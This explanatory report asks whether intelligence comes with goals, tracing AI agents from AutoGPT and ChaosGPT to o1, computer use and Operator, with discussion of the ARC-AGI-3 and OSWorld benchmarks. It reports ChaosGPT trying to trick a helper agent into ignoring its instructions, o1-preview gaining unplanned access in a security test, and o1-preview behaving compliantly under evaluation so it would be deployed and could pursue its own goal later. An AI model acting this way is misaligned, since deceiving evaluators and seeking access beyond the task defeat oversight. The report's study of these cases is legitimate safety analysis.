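# AI agents from AutoGPT to Operator as evidence on whether intelligence comes with goals

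## The claim that intelligence needs no goals, and why agents are offered as evidence

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards some outcome, adjusting to what happens on the way. A program that books a flight by opening a browser, comparing fares and filling in the forms is an agent, whereas one that answers questions about fares and leaves the booking to a person is a tool AI. Since 2023 developers have released several agents built on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. AutoGPT (2023) ran such a model in a loop towards a given goal. Anthropic's computer use (2024) and OpenAI's Operator (2025) let models use a screen, mouse and keyboard. Over the same period, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 learned through reinforcement learning (RL) to work through problems at length before answering. In RL, a system tries things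 and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

These systems have become evidence in an older dispute about what intelligence is. Some researchers hold that intelligence is an ability to learn and solve problems, and that goals are separate and must be supplied by somebody. If this view, which this report calls goal-free intelligence, is right, people could have very capable AI that wants nothing, and they could choose not to build AI whose aims conflict with its makers'. Other researchers expect goals to come with ability. Definitions of intelligence also differ on whether to include goals. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across many environments, while François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, left goals out of his definition.

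### Intelligence as efficiency, and as a tool

Chollet (2019) argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill is the wrong thing to measure. A developer can buy skill at chess with enough training data or enough hand-written rules, and the resulting program may be useless at anything else. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his formula scores a system on each task by a ratio,

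generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and averages the result over a range of tasks, with more credit for reaching a higher level of skill. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task departs from what the system has already met. Priors are the relevant knowledge it started with, and experience is the relevant information it took in while learning. Two systems that end up playing a game equally well can therefore get very different scores: the one that needed ten games is more intelligent than the one that needed ten million.

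In this scheme, goals come from the task. Each task has a scoring function, and the intelligent system has to produce a program that scores well on it. The result does not depend on who wrote the scoring function or on whether the system would pursue anything after the task ends. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of rival definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), also interprets Chollet's definition as not depending on whether a system sets its own goals. It adds that the definition leaves open whether doing well on prompted tasks is all that general intelligence requires.

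Chollet has also argued that intelligence is not dangerous in itself, according to the notes to *Pattern Recognition vs True Intelligence* (2024), an interview on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. The notes summarise him as saying that intelligence is just a tool for turning information into useful models, and that what matters is how people choose to use it. Five years earlier he had emphasised how remote the question seemed. "We have never created an autonomous intelligent system," he said in The Verge's *Why video games and board games aren’t a good measure of AI* (2019), and he saw no sign that anyone would in the foreseeable future. He compared worrying about superintelligence to someone in 1600 asking how a cannon able to destroy a city could spare the innocent.

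He made that claim before any of the agents above existed. Whether they disprove it depends on what "autonomous" means. Operator clicks through a website without a person choosing each click, but a person gives it the task.

However, a definition that leaves goals out does not show that anything could be highly intelligent without them, and no new product changes this. One can define a horse's speed without mentioning its lungs, but no horse gallops without them. Chollet's definition makes goal-free intelligence coherent, but whether anyone can build it depends on how machines become good at learning, which the definition does not cover.

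Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded task, including the task of developing further systems. Drexler argued that such a collection could do whatever people might want from a single superintelligent agent, without needing one mind with plans for the world. He therefore treats AI as a pool of resources that people draw on and arrange. He accepts that some services may act as agents, pursuing a limited goal for a limited time, but denies that high capability requires a unified system with long-range aims. His thesis is about how people could organise capable systems, so it doesn't depend on whether Chollet's definition is a good one.

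### Three claims that travel together

The sentence "an AI pursues goals only because people build it to" contains more than one claim. The separability claim is that a system can be highly capable without pursuing goals. The deliberateness claim is that AI systems act as agents because people choose to build them that way. The by-product claim, which conflicts with the separability claim, is that training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it goal-directed whether or not anyone wants that. Its defenders include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk.

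The deliberateness claim is compatible with either of the other two. If separability holds, a company that wants an agent takes a capable system and deliberately adds goal pursuit to it. If goal-directedness instead comes with training on hard tasks, the company still wants an agent, says so in its launch announcement, and deliberately trains one, but it would have got something like an agent anyway. Similarly, a brewer wants alcohol in the beer, but yeast turns sugar into alcohol whatever the brewer wants. A company's intentions therefore don't show whether goal-directedness comes with training.

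The problem with the original sentence is the word "only". It is almost undeniable that people build agents deliberately, but the claim that AI would pursue no goals if they stopped is much bigger, and it is true only if separability holds.

Separability is a claim about what is possible, while the by-product claim is about what a certain kind of training does, so the two are not quite opposites. Both could be true if AI could reach high capability either through training on success at tasks or without it. They directly conflict only if there is no way to do it without such training, or if that way stops short of the capabilities people care about.

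In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave three separate reasons to expect AI that plans and acts towards objectives. First, such AI is useful, because much of what people want done requires long runs of action in a changing world. Second, with the available techniques, the most efficient way to build a capable system may be to train an agent, even for a job that a tool could have done. Third, agency may emerge as a by-product of sophistication in systems trained for something else, once they are good enough at it. Carlsmith put the chance of strong incentives to build such systems at 80%, if building them becomes feasible.

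The argument from usefulness bears only on the claim that agency is built deliberately. The argument that agency is a by-product of sophistication more or less restates the by-product claim. The argument from available techniques falls between the two claims, and it may be the most realistic of the three arguments, because a company knowingly chooses a technique and accepts the agency that comes with it.

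Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, had argued earlier in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tool AIs would not stay tools. His economic argument is that a tool has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it. In a business where speed matters, such as securities trading, a firm that lets its system act will beat one that does not. His technical argument is that deciding which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem, when to look something up and which experiment to run next are all actions. A system that has learned to choose these actions well will learn faster and reason better than one that does not make these choices.

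The economic half again supports deliberateness and does not affect the other claims. The technical half is the stronger challenge to Chollet, because it ties agency to efficient learning, which is what he measures. However, it does not establish the by-product claim. A system that chooses its next training example well is pursuing a goal within its own learning, but it may have no goals about the outside world. Showing that the first kind of goal leads to the second requires a further argument about how far such learning behaviour generalises, and Gwern's case about competition does not supply it.

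AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site on AI risk, cites Operator and computer use as examples of developers already building agents. These products are very strong evidence that developers build agents deliberately. They also count against a hope that the idea of goal-free intelligence tends to encourage, that people who could keep AI as a tool would do so. They do not show that a system as capable as the model inside Operator had to be an agent.

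### Supplied goals, subgoals and goals of its own

Part of the confusion comes from the word "goal", which covers at least three things. A supplied goal is an aim that a user or developer gives the system, usually in words, such as booking the cheapest flight to Lisbon. A subgoal is an aim the system adopts only as a step towards another, such as getting past a login page to book that flight. A goal of the system's own would be an aim that nobody supplied, that persists across tasks and that the system pursues for its own sake. An agent would have such a goal if it steered every later booking towards one airline, for different users who never asked for it, and did so for no further purpose.

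Defenders of goal-free intelligence can accept that agents have supplied goals and subgoals, because a tool that someone points at a target is still a tool. But subgoals weaken the inference from "no goals of its own" to "not dangerous", since an agent given a harmless task may choose a harmful step. For example, an agent that can't get past a login page might guess someone else's password.

Chollet's latest benchmark is a good place to test the distinction. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded with Mike Knoop, has published a series of puzzle tests based on his 2019 definition of intelligence. The first two versions used still grids of coloured cells. The third, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and consists of small video games that the player has never seen, with no text or instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, can press a handful of keys and sometimes click,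 and must find out what the keys and objects do and what counts as winning. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's contest, lists "goal acquisition" among the new abilities the games require.

Scoring is based on the idea of intelligence as efficiency. The AI's score for a level is (*h/a*)², where *h* is the number of actions a representative good human player takes to finish the level when playing the game for the first time, and *a* is the number the AI takes. The score is capped for unusually fast play. An AI that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1%.

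The ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) names four components of what it calls agentic intelligence: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning with execution. It defines goal-setting as identifying "interesting or desirable future states" without explicit instructions, and adds that the agent must decide what to target from "its own intrinsic drive and environmental cues". Taken literally, an intrinsic drive is a goal of the system's own, and it would be odd for the leading advocate of intelligence as a tool to produce a benchmark that required one.

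The test does not require an intrinsic drive. The prompt that the foundation gave every model at launch begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." This supplies the goal. The system has to work out what counts as winning in this game, and each answer it reaches, such as getting the block to the matching shape, is a subgoal under the instruction to win. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* described the same four components in September 2026 but dropped the intrinsic drive. It described goal-setting as identifying target states "with only sparse rewards", which fits the test better.

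The foundation also gave the human players a goal, paying them for the session plus five dollars for each game they solved. A few skipped quickly through the games, dropping hard ones to try more of the easy ones. The foundation excluded their sessions from its analysis because they had apparently misread the incentive. It thus treated players who pursued other aims as noise, and an AI with a goal of its own would similarly show up on this test as a low score.

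Frontier models have improved quickly at the games. The best score at launch was 0.5%, from Anthropic's Opus 4.6. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the scaffold that passes observations to a model and carries out its moves). It reached 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next. In results the foundation released on December 4, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the standard harness, 81.2% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

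Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributed the September result to the software. That is too strong, since the model scored 62.7% without the adapter, though it did score 37 points higher with it. The gain matters to the question of goals because the adapter gave the model memory but did not tell it what to aim at.

Inferring a goal is not enough to have one. A detective can work out what a burglar was after without wanting it himself. The models go further than the detective, because once they have worked out what counts as a win, they pursue it over many moves and change course when a plan fails. In that sense they have a goal while the game lasts. The scores give no evidence that the goal is their own, or that any of it remains when the game ends. ARC-AGI-3 shows that a supplied goal can now be just a few words, with no explanation of what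 they mean in the particular game, and still lead to long and competent pursuit.

### What evidence could tell the claims apart

A more direct test of whether intelligence can be separated from goals would be to remove a system's goal pursuit and see whether it remains competent. This is easy with a scaffold, because one can remove the loop and the goal and ask the bare model the same questions. It is harder with a model that learned to act during training, because there is no separate part to remove, and changing the instructions may leave the disposition to pursue goals in place. The test also needs a task that doesn't itself require pursuing a goal. ARC-AGI-3 scores winning, so a system that stopped trying to win would score zero even if it understood the game. A fairer test would ask the system to predict the game's next frame, which requires understanding but not goal pursuit.

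It would also help to know whether the competence required training on outcomes, which rewards a system for succeeding rather than for imitating. If models that only learned to predict text matched those trained by RL, the by-product claim would lose most of its force. The record of Chollet's earlier benchmarks is awkward for him here. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that language models without extra reasoning at test time still did poorly on the 2019 puzzles as of March 2026, and that the first systems to break through were o1 and its successor o3, both trained with RL. Those models also reasoned for longer before answering, so the effects of training and reasoning time are hard to separate.

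One modest counterexample is a 2024 contest entry that scored 53.5% on the same puzzles using test-time training, which adjusts a model on the few worked examples that come with each puzzle. The model learned from given answers, and no agent was involved. But it was a specialised puzzle-solver, and Chollet would agree that skill at one kind of task proves little about general intelligence.

The remaining evidence to look for is an aim that nobody set. It would have to appear across unrelated tasks, and the system would have to pursue it to the detriment of what the user asked for; otherwise it could be a subgoal or a mistake. One well-documented case would refute the idea that AI pursues goals only because people build it to. Failing to find one would be weaker evidence for that idea, because the search may have been poor or the systems too limited. In borderline cases, a developer rewards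 one thing and the system learns to seek something slightly different. Under the definitions used here, that aim is not a supplied goal, because people chose only the reward. If it persists across tasks and the system seeks it for its own sake, it counts as a by-product, however deliberate the training was.

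## 2023: AutoGPT puts a loop and a goal around a language model

OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. Sixteen days later Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small Edinburgh software company, uploaded AutoGPT to the code-sharing site GitHub, as Kahn (2023) reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* GPT-4 by itself only produced text in reply to text. AutoGPT was a scaffold for it, meaning ordinary software that sends the model a goal, runs the actions the model proposes and returns the results. AutoGPT is a good place to start looking for an AI's goals because the user typed them in and the program kept them in a settings file.

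### How the loop works

The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. The program's example goals were to increase net worth, grow a Twitter account, and develop and manage several businesses. Later the program could also draft the goals. In *Decoding Auto-GPT*, Maarten Grootendorst asked for a vegan chocolate recipe, and GPT-4 wrote a description and goals for an agent called "RecipeGPT".

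The scaffold then put together a prompt. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023) reproduces one from April 18. The prompt begins with the role and the goals, and tells the model to decide everything without the user's help. It then lists 19 commands, including searching Google, reading a web page, writing a file, running code, starting another agent, doing nothing and declaring the task complete. The model had to reply in a fixed format, with its thoughts, reasoning, plan and self-criticism first and then a single command, so that ordinary software could pick out the command and run it. By default the user approved each command by typing "y", but could approve several in advance or let the program run continuously.

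GPT-4 kept no memory between calls, so the scaffold had to supply it. As Grootendorst explains, the scaffold saved each step in a database that could find related text, had GPT-4 summarise what the agent had done, put the summary into the next prompt beside the goals, and repeated the cycle. LangChain, a software library for linking model calls, included its own version of AutoGPT, in which the loop begins "while True" and the programmer passes in the goals as a list.

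Corin (2023), in *Auto-GPT*, recorded a run on a small task. He set two goals: find a simple and healthy recipe, and write it to a file on his computer. The model proposed a web search, which the scaffold ran. The model then picked a page on the Food Network's site from the results and proposed opening it with the question "Find a simple and healthy recipe". The scaffold returned the answer that the page's text did not provide this information. That answer went into the next prompt, and the model proposed the same site again. After a few rounds of this, the model recommended a Tuscan vegetable soup, with a link that did not work.

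Other people built similar programs within days. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, had wanted to automate a whole company but built BabyAGI, a simpler agent that kept a list of tasks, put them in order and worked through them. The script was about 140 lines long, according to VIPS's *BabyAGI (Original 2023)*. Nakajima told Kahn that he was primarily an investor, not a software developer. His first version only wrote responses to its tasks, and other developers soon added the ability to act on them.

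In early April an AutoGPT user set up ChaosGPT. The Decoder described it as a modified AutoGPT that ran on the older, weaker GPT-3.5 and had the goal of destroying humanity instead of building a business. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* listed global dominance and immortality among its other goals. ChaosGPT searched for the most destructive weapons, settled on the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb, and planned to tweet about it to attract followers. It started a second agent to help with research. When that agent replied that it was focused only on peace, ChaosGPT tried to trick it into ignoring its instructions, failed, and went back to searching Google. At the time of the Vice article, it had posted two tweets to an account with 19 followers.

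### Why long tasks failed

AutoGPT was very popular but not very useful. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On AutoGPT*, an April 2023 blog post, that it had so far accomplished almost nothing, apart from some reports that it was good at market research. New Atlas' *The insane promise* looked at claims that the program had built a whole website and found that it had made only a contact form on a coloured background. The project's documentation, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, warned that the program might do badly in complex business settings and asked users to share their results if it did well.

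AutoGPT was also expensive. Xiao (2023), in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, estimated that a small task took about 50 steps. Each step cost 28.8 cents if it used all the text GPT-4 could handle at once, which brought the task to $14.40. A user who paid this for a Christmas recipe would pay it again for a Thanksgiving one, because the program could not save the method it had found. Xiao also cited users whose agents had been stuck in a loop all night.

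Much of the trouble with long tasks comes from errors compounding over many steps. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the task. Then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 95% reliability per step, a 20-step task succeeds about 36% of the time, and Xiao's 50 steps about 8% of the time. At 99%, the figures are about 82% and 61%.

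Both assumptions are rough. Errors tend to cluster, since a badly laid out website can spoil several steps in a row, so more runs are free of errors than the formula predicts for the same average reliability. Repair matters more, because if the agent noticed and fixed half its mistakes, 95% reliability would work like 97.5%, and 20 steps would succeed about 60% of the time. AutoGPT's designers tried to get the agent to correct itself by including self-criticism in each reply, but this often didn't help. When Corin asked for investment ideas, the agent kept trying to download the same Forbes article. On a second attempt, it wrote a plan that included executing trades and then chose the command to do nothing. He told it to find stocks worth buying, and it produced the same plan and did nothing again.

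The arithmetic also limits what we can infer about goals from these failures. An agent that makes one uncorrected error in every 20 steps will look aimless after an hour, however clear its goal. If it got 99% of steps right, it would look far more determined, even with the same loop and goal.

### Where the goal was

AutoGPT directly supports the separability claim. A user could replace "increase net worth" with "destroy humanity" without changing anything inside the model. Deleting the goals and closing the program left the chatbot as capable as before. Mowshowitz wrote in *On AutoGPT* that models like GPT-4 "do not have goals" in their basic form. The scaffold added persistence to the model's existing abilities, and Mowshowitz noted that most of the favourable reports concerned things that GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot could already do.

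However, a line of text such as "increase net worth" does nothing by itself. GPT-4 could turn it into searches and plans because it had learned from text by people trying to get things done, including business plans, recipes and advice on fixing a boiler. To predict how such text continues, it helps to work out what the writer wants and what would achieve it. Mowshowitz similarly argued that a model trained this way will "know", in some sense, what it means to be an agent. Some critics went further and described language models as imitations of agents from the start. On that view, the goal came only partly from outside the model, because the user supplied its content but the model could already pursue it.

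This objection is right about where the skill came from, but it does not show that GPT-4 had a goal of its own. People write for all sorts of purposes, and a model that learns from all of them can continue a charity's appeal as readily as a swindler's letter. It can know how to pursue a goal without pursuing one itself. The objection does rule out the idea that the model was a neutral store of facts until someone added a goal, because its intelligence already included a general ability to pursue goals, which a short instruction could activate.

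The model also had some dispositions that the user had not typed in. When ChaosGPT asked its helper to research weapons, the helper refused. The refusal is much more likely to reflect OpenAI's safety training than an aim the model had developed by itself, but it means that changing the goal did not change everything that guided the agent's behaviour.

The deliberateness claim is not comforting. Gwern had argued that competition would push firms to turn tools into agents. By April 2023 Adept AI, one of several startups building commercial AI assistants, had raised $415 million, according to Kahn. But individuals could run agents too, because AutoGPT and BabyAGI were free apart from the charge for calls to OpenAI's models. One user told an agent to destroy humanity. Mowshowitz had hoped that people might leave AI as a tool. "We've checked with actual humans about the possibility of kindly not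 doing that," he wrote, and it "didn't go great". He still thought it better to build agents out of weak models than to wait for strong ones, since people would then meet the dangers gradually.

AutoGPT mostly failed, so it is weak evidence about capable agents. Mowshowitz discussed an argument by the essayist Sarah Constantin that AutoGPT was not an agent in the sense that matters for catastrophic risk. In her view, a dangerous agent would need to understand cause and effect, and to keep its goal even when its way of describing the world changed. Corin's agent lost track of its goal while planning a dinner party. To choose appetisers, it checked a web page for which recipes were easy and could be made in advance. The page did not give that information, so the agent got no further, even though the page seemed to contain what it needed. A subgoal had displaced the goal it was meant to serve,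 but this was a mistake rather than a new aim, and it is little guide to what a more competent system would do with its subgoals.

### Are readable goals safer?

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023) that developers should favour what they call language agents, such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI. These agents store their goals, beliefs and plans as sentences and use a language model to reason about them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered this safer because people can read the goals. Their argument requires only that the agents "function as though they have desires and beliefs", not that they have real desires.

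Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compared these agents with systems that learn a goal from rewards. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. It learned to turn the red brick upside down. A language agent would get the instruction in English, and its model would not treat flipping a brick as stacking it. Another system learned to open chests with keys in a world where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it collected more than it could use. A language agent would treat keys only as a means of opening chests. If a language agent formed a dangerous plan, people could find it by reading the agent's files.

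They illustrated the benefit with Carlsmith's estimates, which imply a 10% chance of catastrophe from loss of control if people build artificial general intelligence. This is the product of four probabilities: 0.4 that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, 0.65 that some systems seek power, 0.4 that they permanently disempower humanity, and 0.95 that this is an existential catastrophe. Dividing the first and third by ten and halving the second reduces the result to about 0.05%, while milder reductions give 1.9%. These reductions are illustrative, and no experiment supports a factor of ten.

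ChaosGPT is not a counterexample to their claim, which concerns AI that escapes human control, because ChaosGPT did what its user asked. But it shows the risk of an agent that accepts any goal given in plain English. The philosopher Yum later objected that making AI easier to align also makes it more useful to malicious people. Kirk-Giannini replied that he shared many of those concerns, but that the original argument was about loss of control.

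A more direct reply is that a model may interpret a goal differently from the person who wrote it. "Grow Twitter Account" could mean winning readers or buying fake followers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on the model's common sense to settle such cases, which is reasonable for ordinary requests. But the goal then depends on the model's interpretation, which nobody can read in a file. The agent's written plans can also be misleading. Corin's agent wrote that it would execute trades while it repeatedly did nothing.

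Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought it unlikely that a future model would secretly promote goals of its own through the agent, partly because nothing informs the model that its outputs control an agent. That may be true of the simulated villagers they used as their main example, but it is false of AutoGPT. *AutoGPT's Prompt* tells the model in its first line that it is an AI built to run businesses autonomously, and then lists the commands it can use. Their stronger reason is that running the agent does not change the model, so a secret long-term plan would have to go into the agent's memory, where people could see it. But a model that arrived at the same plan each time it read the same situation would not need to store it.

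In 2023 some writers on AI safety expected the model and the goal to become harder to separate. They called the gap between how well GPT-4 could think in a single reply and how badly it carried out long plans "agency overhang", and feared that better scaffolds or training could close it suddenly. As far as they knew, nobody had yet trained a language model to act more coherently inside a scaffold like AutoGPT, but they predicted that people would try and thought the gains could be large. A commenter on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's essay similarly expected developers to train separate models for short conversations and for autonomous work. The reply was that a model trained to act and then left to operate in the world is not a language agent in their sense. That is fair as a definition, but it means their case for safety depends on developers not building such models. Deleting the goal from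 such a model's prompt would not remove its trained tendency to pursue goals.

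## 2024 to early 2025: o1, computer use and Operator are trained to act

AutoGPT relied on a model that had learned mostly by predicting text, and it rarely recovered from mistakes. Between September 2024 and January 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic released o1, computer use and Operator, which they had trained to complete tasks. If such training makes a model pursue goals, a user can't remove that tendency by deleting a line from a settings file, as they could remove a goal from AutoGPT.

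### From predicting text to rewarding success

A model that learns by prediction is given the start of a passage and predicts the next word, and training adjusts it to make the writer's actual word more likely. Some researchers hoped that enough of this training would produce general intelligence. According to The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in a 2023 interview that predicting text well means understanding the reality behind it. But this training only rewards matching the text, so if students often make a certain algebra mistake, a model that predicts their homework well will make it too.

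Reinforcement learning uses a score instead. In its basic form, the model attempts the same problem several times and a program checks the results. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely in proportion to

reward for the attempt − average reward over all the attempts.

Suppose a model tries an algebra problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average from each reward gives each success a weight of +0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. Once the model gets six out of eight right, a success has a weight of +0.25 and a failure −0.75. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

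The calculation doesn't take into account how the model reached its answer. One of the two successful attempts may have been a derivation without errors, while in the other the model made a mistake, found a contradiction and started again. Both get +0.75, and because that weight applies to the whole attempt, training reinforces finding the contradiction and starting again as well as the answer. A lucky guess would also get +0.75, as would an attempt that exploited a fault in the checking program.

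This helps explain why such training made agents work better. People mostly publish finished work, so a model that learns only from text sees few examples of someone recovering from a mistake partway through. A model that practises on problems makes many mistakes, and the attempts that recover from them earn a reward. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2025) wrote that models trained against automatically checkable rewards learn, without being shown how, to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back and forth until they work things out.

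*The Paradigm* (2025), an essay on a researcher's blog, explains that earlier systems, including language models, had used RL for fairly narrow purposes, such as playing one game well or being helpful in conversation. The leading labs then began to use it on a wide range of problems, including mathematics and programming. *Teaching AI to reason* notes that RL works best where answers can be verified, which is easier for a computer program than for an essay.

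The reward is a number that the training software uses to adjust the model. The model doesn't need to want it, and it plays no part when the model later answers a user. Training reinforces whatever led to success on thousands of problems with different targets. A general tendency to work towards whatever target the prompt names would do well on all of them, and that tendency isn't tied to any particular target. So the by-product claim could be right that this training creates goal pursuit, even if the resulting model has no goal of its own.

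### What the companies trained, and what they wanted

OpenAI has not published o1's exact method, so the example above illustrates the principle and may differ from what the company did. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes a large-scale RL algorithm that taught the model to use its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer. The model learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and try a different approach when the current one was not working. The Chinese company DeepSeek was more open about its methods. According to Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025*, DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model showed that RL could develop reasoning-like behaviour.

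o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12%. OpenAI hoped people would use o1 for science, programming and mathematics, and launched it as a model to consult. A person asked a question and decided what to do with the answer, so o1 was a tool AI in most of its early uses. While reasoning, though, it constantly chose what to try next and when to give up. Gwern argued in 2016 that systems that learn to make such choices would be more intelligent than those that don't, and o1 is good evidence that he was right.

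However, o1 was not yet a good agent in the outside world. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, put two early versions, o1-preview and o1-mini, into simple scaffolds. Both models struggled to use tools and respond to feedback, according to o1's system card, a report on its safety testing (OpenAI, 2024). They were more useful as advisers to other models, in agents that performed about as well as the best public model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training on hard problems had not automatically produced competent action, which counts against the strongest version of the by-product claim. But METR thought most of the failures were fixable, so the models may have been missing only a little.

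Anthropic released computer use for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024. The model receives a screenshot, counts how many pixels to move the cursor, and clicks or types. *Developing a computer use model* reports that Anthropic trained the model on only a few basic programs, including a text editor and a calculator, without internet access. Anthropic was surprised at how quickly the skill carried over to other programs. The model also retried tasks when it met obstacles.

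The claim that this training carried over to other software is plausible, because Claude could do some tasks in office programs and web browsers, which are much more complicated than a calculator. But Claude had already been trained on a great deal of text about software, and Anthropic credited the result partly to Claude's other skills. The company published no before-and-after comparison showing how much the new training added. It also didn't specify whether the training rewarded outcomes or copied demonstrations, so computer use is weaker evidence about RL than o1 or Operator.

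Anthropic described computer use as mainly "lowering the barrier" to applying abilities that the model already had. That fits the separability claim quite well, since most of the intelligence was there before the model could act on a screen. It is less reassuring for anyone who hopes to keep AI as a tool. If a little training on a calculator program can turn a capable model into an agent, a developer who chooses not to build agents leaves only a small step undone, and somebody else can easily take it.

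OpenAI was more specific about how it trained Operator, which it released in January 2025. The *Operator System Card* (2025) says that supervised learning, which teaches a model from examples with known answers, gave Operator the basic ability to read screens and click accurately. RL gave it "reasoning, error correction, and the ability to adapt to unexpected events". By OpenAI's account, then, the abilities that AutoGPT had most obviously lacked came from RL. Operator still ran in a loop of screenshots, reasoning and actions, but OpenAI had trained its model for that loop.

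Operator was for errands such as ordering groceries and booking restaurants. In the trials listed in OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), Operator put a shopping list into a to-do app in all ten attempts, but found a suitable townhouse in Seattle in only three of ten. It found a London concert hall in three attempts out of ten, and in eight when the request gave more exact hours and suggested using the site's filters. In a separate test of 100 typical requests without safeguards, the model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Five were hard to reverse or possibly serious, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

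OpenAI reduced the risk from such errors by about 90%, mainly by having the model ask for confirmation before it acted. On 607 test tasks, the finished version asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. This matters for the deliberateness claim because OpenAI chose how much the agent could do without a person, as well as choosing to build it. OpenAI had also wanted an agent for a long time. Casey Chu, who worked on the ChatGPT agent that followed Operator later in 2025, traced the project to "World of Bits", a 2017 research paper on using computers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's latest agent brings its long-standing 2017 vision for advanced AI capabilities*.

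### OSWorld and the case against easy separability

OSWorld tests whether an AI can operate a full computer. One task reads, "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." Anthropic reported that at launch, Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks using only screenshots, or 22.0% when allowed more steps. Three months later, Operator's model scored 38.1%, compared with 72.4% for humans.

Anthropic announced that its Sonnet models had reached 72.5% on OSWorld by early 2026. On a corrected version of the test, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August and the best complete agent system at 90.2%. Developers can now access computer use through Anthropic's standard interface without signing up for a trial version.

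These numbers make the progress look a little smoother than it was. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in its review *OSWorld* that most tasks take fewer than ten steps and that a major update in July 2025 changed most of them. About 15% of the tasks need only typed commands, and another 30% can rely heavily on short programs, so a high score doesn't always mean skill with a mouse.

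A harder successor, OSWorld 2.0, leaves more room for improvement. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on it with partial credit, taking about 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% on a modified version, but only 41.7% when a task had to be entirely right. Small errors still add up over long tasks, though much more slowly than in 2023.

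The OSWorld scores can't show that high capability requires training on outcomes, because OSWorld, like ARC-AGI-3, gives credit only for reaching a goal. Operator's model also differed from Claude in more than its training, and OpenAI compared it with people and rival systems, not with a copy that had learned only from demonstrations.

The mathematics scores are better evidence. Solving an equation doesn't require booking or clicking on anything, so a tool should in principle be able to do it, but the large improvement came with RL. Longer reasoning also contributed, but OpenAI's charts show o1's accuracy rising with both the amount of RL and the time spent thinking. These effects may not be independent, since more training might teach a model to use its time better or to think for longer. Intelligence may still be separable from goals, because another method might reach the same level. But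 defenders of that view need to identify the method, and by 2025 the leading companies were putting their effort into RL.

In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) combined the two lines of work by replacing Operator's original model with one based on o3. People could now use the same kind of model to answer mathematics questions and to fill in web forms.

### Conduct nobody asked for

Training that ignores how a model reaches its result should sometimes produce surprising methods. In one of OpenAI's security tests, a fault had made the intended solution impossible, but an early version of o1-preview passed using a method nobody had planned. OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of ordinary troubleshooting, but added that the case "reflects key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to similar subgoals,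 such as gaining access or resources, because these help with almost any goal.

Both descriptions are fair. The model was pursuing the goal it had been given, and the extra access was a subgoal, so the case does not show that the model had a goal of its own. But a person who sets a goal usually has certain ways of reaching it in mind and has not thought to forbid others. OpenAI observed that better reasoning led to more of this behaviour, which makes sense, since a weaker model would have got stuck.

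Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, set up a sharper conflict by strongly urging a model to pursue a goal, such as economic growth, and then letting it find a file showing that its developers wanted something else. While apparently under test, o1-preview sometimes acted as the developers wished, and wrote that this would get it deployed so that it could pursue its original goal afterwards. Here too, people had supplied the goal, and the model came up with the deception as a step towards it.

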